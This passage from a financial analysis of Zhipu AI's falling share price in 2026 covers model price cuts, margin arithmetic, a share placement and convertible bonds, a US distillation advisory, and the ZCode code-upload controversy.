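Models also differ in how many tokens they need for the same task. GLM-5.3-Flash generated 150 million tokens to answer the questions in the Artificial Analysis index, against a median of 64 million for similar models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The table gives every model the same number of tokens, so it may make GLM-5.3-Flash look cheaper than it is.

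### How DeepSeek lowered its costs

The KV cache (short for "keys and values") holds the intermediate results that servers store for text they have already processed. During a request, the cache sits in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, expensive and in short supply. Between requests, the servers can move it to ordinary solid-state drives.

V4.1 Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory for its KV cache as DeepSeek's previous generation, and an eighth as much space on drives, according to DeepSeek (2026). A group of servers with 800 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory free for caches would have room for 100 long coding sessions at once if each took up 8 gigabytes, and 400 if each took up 2. Handling more sessions at once lowers the cost of each token. The saving on drives lets DeepSeek keep eight times as much old text for the same money, so more requests can reuse text already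 in the cache.

DeepSeek also reduced the computation needed for each token. The model has 552 billion parameters but uses only 8 billion of them for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. GLM-5.3-Flash uses 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters for each token.

Zhipu had also reduced the size of its KV cache. According to *智谱发布今日上线并开源多模态模型GLM-5.3-Flash* (杨, 2026), the KV cache of GLM-5.3-Flash, averaged over the model's layers, is less than a quarter the size of GLM-5.3's. It was still not the smallest in Zhipu's own comparison with DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K3. Two weeks later, DeepSeek cut the size of its own cache by another three quarters. This probably explains some of the gap between the prices of 0.23 yuan and 0.02 yuan, although the two companies also use different chips and may be aiming for different profit margins.

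A developer can keep its lower prices indefinitely if its costs have fallen, but if it is giving up margin to win customers, it needs someone to fund the losses. Outsiders cannot easily tell which is happening because none of these developers publishes its cost per token.

DeepSeek seems to have cut its prices mostly because its costs fell. Its largest reduction, 60%, was on cached input, where the memory saving helps most, and it barely lowered the output price. Investors in memory chips also seem to have believed that DeepSeek needs less memory, which a subsidy would not have caused. Shares in Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix each fell more than 3% on 11 September, partly on worries about demand for memory, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s low-cost model deals fresh blow to rivals OpenAI, Z.AI*.

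The reason for Xiaomi's price cut in May is less clear. Its engineers had reduced the amount of cache data moving between different kinds of storage to about a seventh, and made room for almost five times as many cached tokens, according to 站长之家's *小米MiMo-V2.5系列API降价*. These savings are large, but the price of cached input fell by even more, 96% to 99%. Either the old price included a very high profit or Xiaomi gave up some of its margin.

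Bloomberg Intelligence thought Chinese developers were still putting market share ahead of profit, according to 联合早报's *中美AI价格战加剧 DeepSeek推超低价模型*. The immediate pressure on Zhipu is the same whether its rivals' low prices come from subsidies or lower costs, because customers compare prices. A subsidy may end, but a design that is cheaper to run would remain available, because DeepSeek has published the weights of V4.1 Flash and a technical report on it. Other cloud companies can run the model themselves, and Zhipu's engineers can study the design, though using it would mean training a new model.

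### What a 30% price cut does to the margin

In the first half of 2026 Zhipu's API business had a gross margin of 24.6%, so for every 100 yuan of revenue it had 75.40 yuan of direct costs. If the price of a token falls by a fraction *p* and the cost of serving it by a fraction *c*, the new margin is:

1 − 0.754 × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − p)

The table applies this to a price cut of 30%. The last column shows how many tokens Zhipu would then have to sell, compared with before, to earn the same gross profit.

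| Fall in cost per token | Revenue | Cost | Gross profit | Gross margin | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 100 | 75.4 | 24.6 | 24.6% | – |
| None | 70 | 75.4 | −5.4 | −7.7% | no number is enough |
| 10% | 70 | 67.9 | 2.1 | 3.1% | 11.5 times |
| 20% | 70 | 60.3 | 9.7 | 13.8% | 2.5 times |
| 30% | 70 | 52.8 | 17.2 | 24.6% | 1.4 times |
| 40% | 70 | 45.2 | 24.8 | 35.4% | the same |

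If Zhipu cut prices by 30% and the cost of a token did not change, it would lose money on every token, and selling more would increase the loss. Prices 30% lower would have reduced first-half revenue by 248 million yuan, almost as much as the whole company's gross profit of 252 million. Even if costs also fell by 30%, Zhipu would have to sell 43% more tokens to earn the same gross profit, because it would keep the same percentage of a lower price.

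Extra tokens cost Zhipu little only when it has idle computing capacity. With enough of it, selling 43% more tokens would make up for a 30% price cut, even if no technical improvement lowered Zhipu's costs. But Zhipu was still short of computing power at busy times at the end of August, and serving many more customers at those hours would have required more servers.

The increase of 43%, or even 150%, has to come from tokens that customers buy only because of the lower price, on top of the growth that investors already expected. The company's token volume had grown more than 40-fold in eight months, but much of that growth would probably have come without a price cut.

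Costs were also falling at Zhipu, which reported an 80% drop per token between January and the end of August. If that saving shows up in the second-half accounts, the company could cut prices by 30% and still widen its margin. The first-half accounts are a reason for caution. The API margin was far above the −0.4% of a year earlier, but it had risen only about three percentage points since the second half of 2025, even though list prices had roughly doubled.

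Zhipu did not make such a cut in September, but its average price could fall without one. The coding job above costs 10.20 yuan on GLM-5.3 and 1.14 yuan on GLM-5.3-Flash. If customers moved a third of their GLM-5.3 jobs to the Flash model, Zhipu's revenue from those customers would drop by 30%. Its costs would also fall, since the Flash model is cheaper to run. The effect on profit would depend on whether costs fell as fast as revenue.

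### Zhipu's advantage in price

Analysts cited by 冯轶 said Zhipu and other Chinese developers had won customers by offering good models at low prices, which no longer set any of them apart once everyone was cutting prices. Several other news outlets repeated this explanation.

This does not fit the reasons investors gave for buying the shares in the spring, which were that Zhipu could raise its prices. In June, GLM-5.2 cost almost five times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro. Investors also did not seem to object when Zhipu itself released a cheap model. The shares rose more than 6.3% on the morning after it launched GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the flagship's price, according to Global Times' *Zhipu AI releases GLM-5.3-Flash model, powered by 100,000 domestically made chips*.

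The price cuts explain the fall in Zhipu's shares better when GLM-5.3 is compared with American models, because it had been much cheaper than they were. On 21 September the coding job cost 10.20 yuan on GLM-5.3, 25.20 yuan on Claude Opus 5 and 20.16 yuan on GPT-5.6 Sol at its promotional price. GLM-5.3 therefore saved 60% compared with Opus and almost half compared with Sol. After the cuts of 22 September, it saved 32% compared with Opus 5.5 and nothing compared with GPT-6 Sol. Zhipu had presented GLM-5.3 as being in the same class as GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-6 Sol improved on GPT-5.6 Sol's test results, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026).

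GLM-5.3 also had much cheaper competitors in China. The same job cost 0.82 yuan on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a twelfth of GLM-5.3's price, and MiMo now ranked higher. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was cheaper still. It had the best published scores on several tests of software engineering and automation, though it trailed the leading American models in graduate-level science. Artificial Analysis calls this problem the DeepSeek "death zone", in which a developer must either charge less than DeepSeek and its Chinese peers or offer something plainly better.

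The pressure therefore fell mainly on the flagship, GLM-5.3. Zhipu earned all its first-half API revenue before GLM-5.3-Flash existed, from models that cost at least several times as much. A customer who keeps paying for GLM-5.3 must think it is worth about 25 times the off-peak price of V4.1 Flash for long coding jobs. Some customers may have good reason to think so, because a failed job wastes a programmer's time, which costs far more than 10 yuan. Others may need open weights so they can later run the model on their own machines, which rules out Sol and Opus but not the Chinese rivals.

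The American price cuts came too late to explain most of September's fall in the shares, which had already dropped to HK$735.50 by midday on 14 September. They explain at most part of the remaining decline to HK$610.50. DeepSeek's cut came early enough that it could have had a larger effect, but investors received other bad news in the same week.

### Goldman Sachs on pricing power

The US investment bank Goldman Sachs thought developers of models with advanced abilities, including the ability to work with images and other media, could still hold their prices fairly well, Báo Mới reported. Developers of cheap models were already in a price war. Goldman expected the prices of these models to reach about $0.10 to $0.20 per million tokens in the second half of 2026. It expected gross margins on them to remain under pressure because some well-funded Chinese developers could operate for a while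 at no profit or at a loss. It also expected lower prices to lead more businesses and people to use AI.

By 22 September, new input on the cheapest models had reached that range. It cost $0.10 on GPT-6 Luna and $0.15 on both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash off-peak and GLM-5.3-Flash. Zhipu charges slightly more for GLM-5.3-Flash in dollars than in yuan. If Goldman meant the average price of three input tokens to one output token, the mix Artificial Analysis uses to group models by price, the three models cost $0.20, $0.26 and $0.24 respectively, and the forecast left room for prices to fall further.

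GLM-5.3 did not clearly belong in Goldman's upper group. It had tied for first place among open-weight models in August, but unlike K3, V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, it could not process images. GLM-5.3 has 744 billion parameters, and Goldman expected several new models with 2 to 5 trillion before the end of the year. It also expected stronger competition in coding, where Zhipu earns much of its money.

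Bloomberg Intelligence doubted that there was a safe upper group. It expected companies to struggle to gain power over prices because developers could enter the market easily and models were becoming more alike. Zhipu's prices give each side some support. The company kept its flagship at 8 yuan for input and 28 yuan for output through the September cuts, and charged the same for GLM-5.4 in December, which suggests that some customers would still pay much more than DeepSeek's price. But the price increases of the first half had stopped. GLM-5.3 launched in August at the same price as GLM-5.2, according to 聯合新聞網's *智譜GLM-5.3 API正式上線 下周開源權重、定價同上一代*. Without further increases, Zhipu could reach its target of a 50% gross margin only by reducing the cost of serving each token.

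## 8 to 21 September 2026: a US accusation, a second capital raising and the ZCode uploads

Zhipu's shares closed at HK$793 on Friday 11 September, a third below their price on 31 August. That weekend the company announced it was raising another HK$39 billion, and by Tuesday afternoon the shares had fallen to HK$668. They recovered to close at HK$794 on 21 September, even though a developer had just shown that Zhipu's programming tool copied users' code to the cloud.

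| Date | Price (HK$) | Change in the day | News at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 September | 793 (close) | – | Zhipu begins its second sale of new shares |
| 14 September | 721 (close) | down 9.1% | First trading day after the announcement |
| 15 September | 668 (afternoon) | down 7.4% | Shares fall below the price of the new ones |
| 18 September | 780 (close) | – | Higher ARR target; developer reports ZCode uploads |
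| 21 September | 794 (close) | up 1.8% | Zhipu publishes ZCode's source code |

### The US accusation of distillation

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu of copying abilities from American models since at least late 2024, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

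Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, which can save time and computing power. The technique is common and has legitimate uses. The agencies accused the six companies of distilling American models on a very large scale, in breach of the owners' terms, and of making this the core of their development strategy. They said Zhipu had collected billions of tokens from OpenAI and Anthropic models by mid-2026 to improve its own models' reasoning, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

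Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that Anthropic had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax earlier in the year. Anthropic had not named Zhipu, so the advisory gave Zhipu's investors new information.

On 9 September, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, according to a translation published by National Law Review. It accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies' own reports showed they distilled Chinese models extensively. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, but also offered talks. Zhipu did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*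 (2026).

The ministry's comparison is inexact because Chinese developers let others build on many of their models, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict who may use theirs.

The advisory was a warning to American developers and imposed no penalty on Zhipu. But the agencies advised the developers to detect suspected distillation and make their models' answers less useful for it. If Zhipu did depend on those answers, its next models would take longer to develop or cost more. That would matter to investors who had bought the shares because GLM was close to the best American models and improving quickly.

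The other risk was sanctions. The Ministry of Commerce said US officials and legislators had threatened them repeatedly since the start of the year. US rules already limited Zhipu's access to advanced chips, so further measures would probably have hurt its foreign sales and its ability to raise money abroad. In June GLM-5.2 had been the most talked-about Chinese open model in the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But American companies could run it on their own machines without paying Zhipu, so a ban would have lost Zhipu mostly future customers.

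Investors in Hong Kong could first react to the advisory on 9 September, the day DeepSeek announced its lower prices. 李 named both as reasons for the fall in Zhipu's shares that week. The timing makes it impossible to say how much each contributed, and the shares had already been falling since 1 September.

### The second placement

In July Zhipu promised buyers of its new shares that it would not issue more until 11 September. It launched its next sale that day, according to Reuters' *China's Z.AI raises $5 billion through share, convertible bond sales* (2026). It signed the agreement on Saturday 12 September and announced it on Sunday.

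Zhipu sold all 21,965,000 new H shares it offered, raising HK$15.68 billion. The price of HK$714 a share was 9.96% below Friday's close and 55% below the July price of HK$1,588. At the same time, Zhipu borrowed 20.14 billion yuan, about HK$23.5 billion, through convertible bonds. Together, the shares and bonds raised HK$39.27 billion after costs, according to am730's *智譜配股兼發可換股債 共籌約393億元*. Including the July placement, Zhipu had raised more than HK$70 billion in about two months, as 黃 pointed out in *智譜瀉近9% 7月解禁抽水逾310億後 火速再配股兼發債籌近400億*.

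The price was about as low as the board could go without asking shareholders for approval again. Because the shares had fallen so fast, the 20% limit on the discount was measured from the five-day average of HK$891.90 rather than the last close, according to 东方财富网's *智谱拟配售净筹156.64亿港元 同时发行201.4亿元零息可转债* (2026). That made the minimum price HK$713.52. In July the board had sold shares well above its minimum.

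### How much the new shares dilute existing holders

The table follows an investor who owned 1% of Zhipu in June and neither bought nor sold.

| | Shares in issue (million) | New shares as a share of the new total | The investor's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 445.8 | – | 1.000% |
| After the July placement | 465.6 | 4.25% | 0.958% |
| After the September placement | 487.6 | 4.50% | 0.914% |
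| If all bondholders convert | 514.0 | 5.13% | 0.867% |

Some reports, including 智通财经's *智谱(02513)拟配售最多2196.5万股新H股及发行本金总额为201.4亿元的可换股债券* (2026), give 5.36% for the bonds, but that figure leaves out the shares Zhipu was selling at the same time. With those shares included, the bonds could add 5.13%.

Shareholders lost value because Zhipu sold the shares at a discount. It sold 21.965 million shares, each for HK$79 less than the market price, so the discount totalled HK$1.74 billion. Spread over 487.6 million shares, that is HK$3.56 each, or 0.45% of the price on 11 September. Holding a smaller percentage of the company does not by itself make a shareholder poorer, because the company also receives the buyers' money.

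Zhipu also had to issue more shares because the price was lower. It sold 22 million shares to raise HK$15.68 billion, when 9.9 million would have raised the same amount at July's price.

### How the convertible bonds work

Bondholders may exchange their bonds for shares at HK$892.50 each, which is 25% above the placement price and 12.55% above the close on 11 September. The bonds fall due on 16 September 2027, a year after the placement closed. They are denominated in yuan, but Zhipu pays in US dollars.

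The bonds pay no interest, and investors paid 1,005 yuan for every 1,000 yuan of face value. They accepted these terms because the bonds also gave them the chance to profit from a rise in the shares. That chance is worth more when a share price moves a lot, and Zhipu's often moved by 10% in a day.

What happens in September 2027 depends on the share price. The next table assumes that Zhipu will owe the face value at that point, as is usual, and that exchange rates will not change.

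| Share price (HK$) | Value of the 26.4 million conversion shares (HK$ billion) | Bondholders' better choice | Result for Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13.2 | Cash | Repays HK$23.5 billion |
| 714 | 18.8 | Cash | Repays HK$23.5 billion |
| 892.50 | 23.5 | Either | – |
| 1,160.25 | 30.6 | Shares | Keeps the money, issues shares |
| 1,588 | 41.9 | Shares | Keeps the money, issues shares |

If its share price is above HK$892.50, Zhipu never has to repay the loan, but its shareholders give up part of the gain. If the shares returned to their July placement price of HK$1,588, bondholders would receive shares worth HK$41.9 billion for a debt of HK$23.5 billion. The HK$18.3 billion difference would be the cost of borrowing without interest.

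If the share price were below HK$892.50, bondholders would want their money back, and the low price would also make it expensive for Zhipu to raise more. The bonds' buyers face a small risk by comparison, because they lose only the extra 0.5% they paid at the start if Zhipu can repay them.

According to Reuters, Zhipu may also redeem all of the bonds early, from 18 February 2027, if the shares have traded at 130% of the conversion price (HK$1,160.25) or more on 20 out of 30 trading days. In practice, announcing an early redemption would make bondholders convert, because the shares would be worth 30% more than the face value they would otherwise receive in cash. Zhipu would then clear this debt months before it was due.

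### How fast Zhipu was spending

Zhipu said its business was developing faster than planned and it had to pay for computing power earlier. By 31 August it had spent all the money from its January offering and 34.92% of the money it raised in July.

The July placement had brought in HK$31.375 billion after costs, according to Lei Diwang's *Zhipu completes HKD 31.4 billion placement for Tang Jie* (2026). Zhipu had therefore spent HK$10.96 billion in the 49 days since 13 July, or about HK$6.8 billion a month. At that rate the remaining HK$20.4 billion would have run out at the end of November 2026. The company had originally expected the money to last until the end of 2027, so it was spending almost four times as fast as planned.

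Zhipu's losses were much smaller than its spending of HK$6.8 billion a month. Its operating loss averaged about HK$420 million a month in the first half of the year. Most of the July money must have gone on payments that are not immediately counted as costs in the accounts, such as repaying loans and paying for computing in advance. At the end of June Zhipu owed banks and computing suppliers about HK$4.3 billion. If it paid off both with the July money, the rest of its spending came to about HK$4.1 billion a month, and at that rate the remaining cash would have lasted until late January 2027.

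Zhipu planned to put 60% of the new money into its next models, a system that would let models train themselves, and computing power. Another 15% was for expansion and acquisitions, and 25% for running costs and the company's finances. It expected to spend all of it by 30 June 2028. Spread evenly until then, the new money and what was left from July came to about HK$3.1 billion a month, less than half Zhipu's monthly spending in July and August. Either its spending would slow considerably or it would need more money before the end of June 2028.

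The plan also runs until nine months after the bonds fall due. If Zhipu spent the money from the two raisings at an even rate, it would have about HK$21.8 billion left in mid-September 2027, less than the HK$23.5 billion it might have to repay. The two raisings alone could not pay for both the whole spending plan and the bond repayment, but Zhipu could also use revenue, borrow again or raise money in its planned Shanghai listing.

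### Whether HK$714 was a good price to sell at

溫傑, a council member of a Hong Kong association of stock analysts, thought the sale was normal. In 李's report he argued that companies list to gain another way of raising money, and that unprofitable companies in expensive industries have to use it repeatedly, citing SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. HK$714 was still more than six times what investors had paid in January. He was less enthusiastic about the shares, because he could not see when Zhipu would make a profit. He would bet on a recovery only with call warrants, which limit how much a buyer can lose.

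Zhipu also had reason to raise capital before the new year. In January 2027 the founders and early investors would be free to sell 178 million H shares, about twice the free float after the September placement. Buyers of new shares might then have demanded a larger discount. If the price of AI models kept falling, investors might also have become less willing to buy Zhipu's shares.

On the other hand, Zhipu still had HK$20.4 billion from July and did not need the money that week. It sold shares after nine days of falling prices, as soon as its promise to the July buyers expired and at almost the lowest price its mandate allowed. Those buyers had already lost half their money. Managers know more about a company's prospects than outsiders do, so investors may have concluded that Zhipu's managers did not expect a better price soon.

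The bonds make the decision easier to defend than the placement alone would. They supplied 60% of the money and will dilute existing shareholders only if the share price rises above HK$892.50. But Zhipu took on a large debt that it may have to repay within a year, while still making losses. Selling only shares would have avoided that debt, but Zhipu would have had to issue another 33 million shares at HK$714.

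### The fall to HK$668 and the recovery

On Monday 14 September the shares fell as much as 10% in the morning and closed 9.08% lower, at about HK$721. 香港商報 reported a price of HK$668 the next afternoon, 6.4% below the placement price. The placement's buyers therefore had a paper loss before they received their shares on 16 September.

The discount explains very little of the fall. It cost existing holders HK$3.56 a share, while the price fell HK$72 on the Monday alone. Monday's drop reduced Zhipu's market value by about HK$34 billion, more than twice what the placement raised.

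MiniMax was not raising any money, but its shares fell 6.52% on the Monday and were down another 7.53% on the Tuesday afternoon. Its total loss was 13.6%, compared with 15.8% for Zhipu. Some investors may have sold MiniMax because they expected it to issue shares next, but the similar losses suggest that much of Zhipu's fall came from worries about Chinese model developers in general. The Hang Seng Tech Index, which covers technology shares more broadly, gained almost 2% that week.

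Some of the selling may also have come from buyers of the bonds. Such investors often sell the company's shares short at the same time. They make money on the short sale if the price falls, and the bond protects them if it rises.

By Friday 18 September the shares were back at HK$780, 17% above Tuesday's price. Mainland Chinese investors, who had been selling leading AI shares earlier in the month, bought HK$7.72 billion more of Zhipu's shares that week than they sold, according to items published with 证券时报's *智谱宣布ZCode完成安全整改，股价拉升翻红*. At an average price of HK$720, that comes to almost 11 million shares, half as many as Zhipu had just issued.

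On the Friday Zhipu also raised its target for annual recurring revenue at the end of 2026 from US$2.4 billion to US$3 billion. It released GLM-5.3-FlashX, a version of its cheap model that answers up to five times as fast and costs 2.5 times as much. The release suggested to investors worried about a price war that some customers might pay extra for speed.

The placement closed on 16 September and the bond issue on the 18th, according to 第一财经's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). By then the shares had regained nearly all they had lost since the announcement, so the capital raising explains little of the fall between June and late September unless its effect was delayed.

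### What a developer found in ZCode

ZCode is Zhipu's desktop program for writing software with GLM models, which can access a programmer's files and carry out tasks there. It passed a million users in mid-August, a month after its launch, and had twice as many by mid-September, according to figures from the broker Soochow Securities cited in *智谱ZCode“偷传代码”风波* (古月, 2026).

On 18 September a developer who writes as ferstar reported that ZCode was uploading users' work without telling them. While clearing space on his laptop, he had noticed an encrypted 313-megabyte file in ZCode's folder. Records stored beside it showed that the program had packed up one of his commercial projects and tried 564 times to upload it. Every attempt failed because the file was too large.

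He then took the program apart to see how it worked and tested it on a small public project. This time the server accepted the upload. The file was only 15 kilobytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devs say Chinese AI company silently uploaded hundreds of megabytes*. The article also mentions a second blogger, Feng Ruohang, with a similar experience.

ferstar's analysis, which DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026) describes in detail, raised several objections:

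- ZCode packed up much more than the current code. Programmers use a system called Git to keep earlier versions of their work. In one archive of 42,411 files, Git's folder made up 86.6% of the contents. Such a folder can contain passwords that a programmer deleted long ago, as well as the names of a company's internal servers.
- Users could not stop it. One setting controlled only whether Zhipu could train models on the data, and another only whether its servers indexed the uploaded files. ZCode made the archives whenever a user was logged in, up to 62 times in a single session. When ferstar deleted one, the program made a new one within half an hour.
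- Users could not open the archives. Only Zhipu's servers had the key. ferstar argued that a backup meant for the user would have left the key with the user.

DoNews also checked ZCode's privacy policy, which covered text, files and code that users submitted in a conversation but did not mention copying whole projects and their history.

### Zhipu's explanation and the audits

Zhipu apologised the same day. It blamed a feature called codebase indexing, which helps users return to earlier versions of their work and can write a guide to a project, called a Repo Wiki. ZCode could upload a project while writing its guide, according to the statement reported by 凤凰网科技's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026). Zhipu said that it destroyed the data as soon as the guide was ready, that the feature had been on by default at launch, and that it had now fixed the problem.

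The explanation did not account for some of the evidence. A guide to a project might need the current code, but it is hard to see why it would need years of deleted files. Zhipu's documentation now said that the feature did not read Git's folder at all, but most of the archive that ferstar examined had come from there. Some users also reported further uploads after the apology.

Zhipu released a new version of ZCode on 19 September. The next evening it announced that companies and developers using its API could apply for it not to store any of their inputs or outputs. 联合早报 noted that OpenAI and Anthropic already offered similar options. Zhipu's option does not cover some functions that have to store files, and the company may keep data for 30 days or more if the law requires it or if the company suspects abuse.

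On 21 September Zhipu published ZCode's source code and the results of two audits. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, found that the cloud storage ZCode had used was empty. The security company NSFOCUS confirmed that Zhipu had deleted all the data there and the storage area itself. Both found that the new version no longer contained the Repo Wiki feature, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】被質疑「偷傳代碼」後，智譜ZCode官宣開源* (2026). Zhipu said it had not kept any of the uploaded code or used it to train models.

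The audits are good evidence that the new version had stopped uploading projects. They are weaker evidence about what happened earlier, because the storage area would be empty whether or not anyone had copied the files before Zhipu deleted them. The deletion is also a little odd, because if Zhipu had destroyed each upload as soon as a guide was ready, there should have been hardly anything left to delete.

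Analysts at the broker China Securities (中信建投) welcomed the publication of the code because developers could now check what ZCode read and sent. Some developers objected that Zhipu had not published everything, that it still offered a closed version, and that users of the open version did not receive the same discounts and free tokens.

On 28 September Zhipu offered more compensation, in the form of 100,000 grants of 100 million tokens each, and promised that ZCode would upload nothing unless the user started the upload, according to IT之家's *智谱 ZCode 宣布已删除涉事云端数据，赠送用户多张重置卡和 1 亿 Token*. The grants total 10 trillion tokens, about a sixth of what programmers used in the free Ox-Alpha test in August.

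### The effect on customers and the shares

Some customers reacted at once. The founder of a small technology company, who had switched from DeepSeek to Zhipu only in August, banned his staff from using ZCode, 古月 reported. An engineer at a leading Chinese robotics company said the company had banned Zhipu's tools too. Another company sent Zhipu a formal letter of complaint, but Zhipu called the accusations untrue, according to 财新网's *智谱被指未经用户允许上传数据 随后致歉并开源ZCode* (2026). Nearly 400 developers joined online groups to demand redress.

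These examples do not show how much revenue Zhipu lost. A company can stop using ZCode and still buy GLM tokens for another programming tool. But businesses that no longer trust Zhipu with their code could run GLM on their own machines instead. The chief scientist of another AI company said he would do more of his work on local models, although his own data had not leaked.

In July, developers had found that Grok Build, a similar tool made by Elon Musk's xAI, uploaded whole projects as ZCode did. Musk promised to delete the data and published the program's code, much as Zhipu did two months later.

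On Monday 21 September, the first trading day after the apology, Zhipu's shares fell more than 5% in the morning but recovered in the afternoon to close at HK$794, up 1.79%. Zhipu had announced the audits and the publication of ZCode's code by about ten o'clock, so the shares did not recover immediately after the news. Investors may have needed time to judge it, or mainland buyers may have kept buying, as they had the week before.

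## 25 September 2026: what HK$300 billion implied and which causes explain the fall

Zhipu's shares closed at HK$794 on 21 September, almost exactly their price before the second capital raising. Four trading days later they closed at HK$633.50, after touching HK$610.50. Price cuts by model developers can account for at most 37% of the fall since June, although the press blamed their price war. More than 60% of the fall had happened by 17 July, and that part little more than reversed the gains of the five trading days up to the peak.

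### Four days of trading

| Date | Zhipu's close (HK$) | Zhipu | MiniMax | Hang Seng Tech Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | 742 | −6.5% | – | – |
| 23 September | 650 | −12.4% | about −4% | −1.3% |
| 24 September | 638.50 | −1.8% | +1.5% | −0.4% |
| 25 September | 633.50 | −0.8% | −1.4% | −1.1% |

The price for the 22nd follows from the next day's close and percentage fall, and the price for the 25th from the 0.78% loss that Báo Mới reported.

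Zhipu's shares fell on 22 September while the Hang Seng Index rose for the third day in a row, led by technology shares, according to 經濟通. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2.6 models that day, and Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, at least six times as many as GLM-5.3 has. Anthropic and OpenAI also released their cheaper models on the 22nd, but almost certainly after the Hong Kong market had closed, so investors there could not react until the next morning.

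News reports gave different reasons for the 12.4% drop on the 23rd. 东方财富网 cited the cheaper American models. The Standard's *Hang Seng Index closes below 25,000 points, Alibaba down 4pc* (2026) cited an investigation of DeepSeek and Moonshot by China's internet regulator, which the American technology site The Information had just revealed. In a 154-page report dated 10 September, Anthropic had accused both companies of passing sensitive user data to its Claude models, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*.

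經濟通 reported that the regulator feared data from China's armed forces, police and companies had reached the United States. The regulator's officials had visited both companies' offices and questioned executives, but had not decided on any penalty. Zhipu was not under investigation, though Anthropic's report also named it, along with Alibaba, MiniMax, SenseTime and Xiaomi. Leonid Mironov, a portfolio manager at Gavekal Capital, said in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms fall on report of DeepSeek, Moonshot probe* that investors feared closer scrutiny, which might slow the development of Chinese models.

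The other companies in Anthropic's report fell less than Zhipu. Alibaba lost 4.4%, MiniMax about 4%, Xiaomi 3.8% and SenseTime 1.6%. This suggests that fear of the regulator was not the main cause, since it should have affected them all about equally. The price cuts fit Zhipu's larger loss better, because GPT-6 Sol now cost about the same as GLM-5.3 for a long coding job. But investors also had a particular reason to fear that a regulator concerned with data would look at Zhipu next, because news that ZCode had been uploading users' code had come out only five days earlier.

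The low of HK$610.50 came on a day when turnover in the whole market dropped to HK$102 billion, the lowest since a half-day session in February, according to Now財經台's *【港股後市】「習特會」憧憬降溫 恒指或考驗24200點* (2026). 經濟通's *觀望習特會港股成交千六億，憂成果低預期恒指收跌72點報24761，A股明休市今挫超1%* reported that mainland investors had been net buyers of Hong Kong shares for fourteen trading days, but they could not trade on the 25th because of the Mid-Autumn Festival. Zhipu's shares fell as much as 4.4% and recovered most of that by the close. The low might have been somewhat higher if mainland buyers had been in the market, although they had been there on the 23rd too.

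### Dividing the fall into periods

Percentage falls don't add up. A share that drops from HK$2,000 to HK$1,000 and then to HK$500 has fallen by 50% twice, but by 75% in total. Logarithms solve the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Each of the two halvings then counts for exactly half of the total fall. For Zhipu the formula is:

share of the fall = ln(price at the start ÷ price at the end) ÷ ln(2,980 ÷ 610.50)

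The denominator is 1.585. The fall from HK$2,980 to HK$1,610, for example, has a logarithm of 0.616, which is 39% of the total.

| Period | Price (HK$) | Change | Share of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June, from the high to the close | 2,980 to 2,410 | −19.1% | 13% |
| To 7 July | 2,410 to 1,610 | −33.2% | 25% |
| To 17 July | 1,610 to 1,107 | −31.2% | 24% |
| To 31 August | 1,107 to 1,195 | +7.9% | −5% |
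| To 11 September | 1,195 to 793 | −33.6% | 26% |
| To the low on 25 September | 793 to 610.50 | −23.0% | 16% |

The prices and percentage losses in two mid-September reports confirm the August close of HK$1,195. The shares ended 15 September at HK$680, down 43.1% in eleven days, according to 經濟通's *恒指全日跌幅擴大至250點收報24667，成交再刷近月低位，寧德時代憂產能受限挫6%*. 李 reported that they were at HK$735.50 at midday on 14 September, down 38.45% since the run of losses began.

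Measured in Hong Kong dollars, 58% of the loss came before the lock-up ended and only 8% after 11 September. This is the right measure for someone who held one share throughout. But a drop of HK$92, like the one on 23 September, is about 12% of a price of HK$742 and only 3% of HK$2,980, so logarithms are better for comparing how strongly investors changed their minds at different times.

The close on 17 July was only HK$10 above the close on 12 June, the last trading day before investors could react to GLM-5.2. So 62% of the fall reversed a rise that had taken five trading days. The reasons investors paid HK$2,980 are at least as important to explaining that part of the fall as the reasons the price later came down.

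### Testing the causes against the dates

A lock-up prevented cornerstone investors from selling until 8 July, when 39% of the fall was over. Other investors may have sold early because they expected the cornerstone investors to sell, but they had known the date since January, and the price still rose 172% in the five trading days to the peak. The shares also rose on the first two days after the lock-up ended.

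A broad sell-off better explains the start of the fall. On 23 June investors expected higher US interest rates, and SpaceX's shares had just lost 16% in a day. South Korea's main index fell 10%, MiniMax 16.5% and Zhipu 10%, to HK$2,170, according to 星岛头条's *恒指挫432点 国指步技术熊 阿里失守「红底」 MINIMAX泻17% 专家料继续跌｜港股收市* (2026). That day's drop was almost 7% of Zhipu's total fall.

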